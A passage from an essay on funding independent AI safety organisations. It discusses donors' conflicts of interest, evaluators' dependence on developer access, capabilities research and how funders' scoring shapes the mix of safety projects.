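This is a good arrangement for research, but OpenAI can decide not to give again. The institute also has its own reasons to stay on good terms with developers, because it needs their cooperation to test their models. It would help to publish who makes the selections and to give some of the places to people with no ties to developers.

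A similar fund could pay evaluators. Developers would contribute to it, and an independent body would decide who evaluates which company. An evaluator could then criticise a developer without risking its fee. But the fund wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the developer would still control the evaluator's access.

### A donor who owns developer shares

A donor whose wealth consists of a developer's shares can have a conflict of interest even without taking orders from the company. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of shares and gives away 5% of their value each year, including $2 million to an evaluator. The evaluator discovers a serious problem, and the share price falls by 10%, so the donor loses $100 million. The evaluator loses only $200,000 if the donor keeps giving in the same proportions, but the whole $2 million if the donor is annoyed and stops funding it.

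The main danger is that donors will prefer not to fund work that could reduce their wealth, such as investigations or campaigns for slower AI development. They could do this sincerely, because people who got rich from a safety-minded developer probably believe the developer is good for the world.

Donations that depend on AI developers' success would also shrink after a disaster, when the public most needs independent investigators. If an organisation gets 60% of its income from such donations and they fall by half, it loses 30% of its income.

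Donors can reduce these risks by selling some shares early, promising fixed amounts for several years and letting someone else choose the grantees. An organisation can limit how much it takes from people with shares in the same company. METR refuses donations from frontier companies' employees, which is a sensible rule for an evaluator, but if every safety organisation adopted it, the field would turn away much of the new money. A theorist who never publishes anything about particular companies needs such a rule less.

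### Access that a developer can withdraw

Dependence on access is harder to escape, because an evaluator with plenty of money still can't study an unreleased model without permission. The August investigation gives direct evidence that this dependence can affect how evaluators report. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their findings. They had taken no payment from OpenAI, so the influence came from the value of future cooperation with OpenAI and other companies.

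This kind of influence would be very hard for a reader to detect. Without hiding anything, a team may put a criticism in a footnote, choose a milder word or not ask for a document it expects the company to refuse to share.

Agreements with developers can give evaluators some protection. The right to publish a company's refusals discourages it from refusing. Transluce can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee. Evaluators would be better protected if they could publish refusals without first agreeing the wording with the developer.

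Funders can help teams walk away from a pilot with bad terms by guaranteeing salaries in advance, so that the team wouldn't have to dismiss anyone. For a team of six working for four months, the guarantee would cover two person-years of salary, which would cost very little compared with Redwood's grant.

Several evaluators should also be able to do the same job, so that a developer can't silence criticism by replacing one of them. This protection is weaker if the developer can choose whichever evaluator demands the least. A common set of minimum conditions would prevent this, and more than 200 researchers have signed a letter proposing one that includes independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Only a law could give evaluators access that a developer can't withdraw. For example, it could require an outside investigation after any incident above a certain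 severity, just as air accident investigators can act without an airline's invitation.

### Funding organisations that decline capabilities research

A funder who thinks safety organisations should stay out of capabilities research can still find plenty of work to fund. Evaluators, incident investigators, theorists and most groups that study open-weight models can do their main work without making models more capable.

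The grant agreement should say what counts as capabilities research and what happens if a project produces some by accident. It should also let a team withhold a risky result and still get credit for it, once an outsider has read it in confidence, so that the funder doesn't penalise the restraint it asked for.

If every grantee declined to do capabilities research, developers would do nearly all the work on how to train large models safely. Few independent researchers would have enough experience of large-scale training to tell whether a developer's explanation made sense. A funder could fill part of this gap by paying evaluators to hire people who have worked at a developer.

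### Funding organisations that accept it

A funder who thinks some capabilities research is worthwhile should fund a few groups to improve a particular AI skill that safety research needs and developers neglect. It should release the money in stages, with the first stage paying for a test on small models of how much the improvement also helps ordinary AI research. It should also give an outsider the power to stop the project. Finally, the funder has to consider the combined effect of all its grants, since 15 projects that each look harmless might do harm together.

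Evaluators are poor candidates for these grants, partly because they would end up judging their own work. According to Reuters, developers already worry that embedded evaluators will take secrets to rivals, and have discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators. An evaluator that also tried to make AI more capable would look like a rival itself and might lose its access.

If every grantee took on capabilities research, there might be nobody left whom both developers and the public would trust to investigate an incident. That trust would be hard to regain, because people will remember for years that a group took part in a capabilities project, even if it dropped the project within months. Funders should therefore keep some organisations entirely out of capabilities research, even if they are fairly confident that the research does good.

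### Funding organisations that use developers' standards

A funder that likes developers' standards will mostly support monitors, detectors and tests of dangerous behaviour. It should count regulators and other evaluators as users of this work, and pay someone other than the applicants to keep part of the test data hidden.

If every grantee used these standards, theory would get almost no funding, and neither would work on problems that company leaders can't yet see. Sampura Research would probably not exist. Its founding idea had a modest result and lost support inside a developer. Developers' standards should work this way when a company has better uses for its staff, but independent funders exist partly to ask whether the company's reasons for stopping apply to everyone else.

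### Funding organisations that reject them

A funder that rejects developers' standards can more easily support theorists and people working on neglected problems. But it needs other ways to notice failure, such as written predictions and regular outside reviews, and it should agree in advance on what would end the grant.

If every grantee rejected developers' standards, fewer safety methods would become usable. Some researchers might spend years on a method that fails the first time someone tries it on a real model. Developers would build some of the missing methods, but mainly the ones they wanted for themselves.

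A mixture of projects is better, but a funder can't reliably get one by adjusting how much its scoring favours measurable results. If 20 grantees with $1 million each had to choose between the detector and the theory in the earlier scoring example, they would all choose the theory with developers' standards weighted at 10%, and all choose the detector at 12%. A funder who wants 15 detectors and five theories has to set aside $5 million for theory and judge those applications separately.

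If Coefficient Giving already supports most of the respected groups, a smaller donor who copies its choices will often pay for work that would have happened anyway. The smaller donor could do more by funding a team to check another team's evaluation, or a critic of the assumptions that Coefficient Giving and its grantees share.
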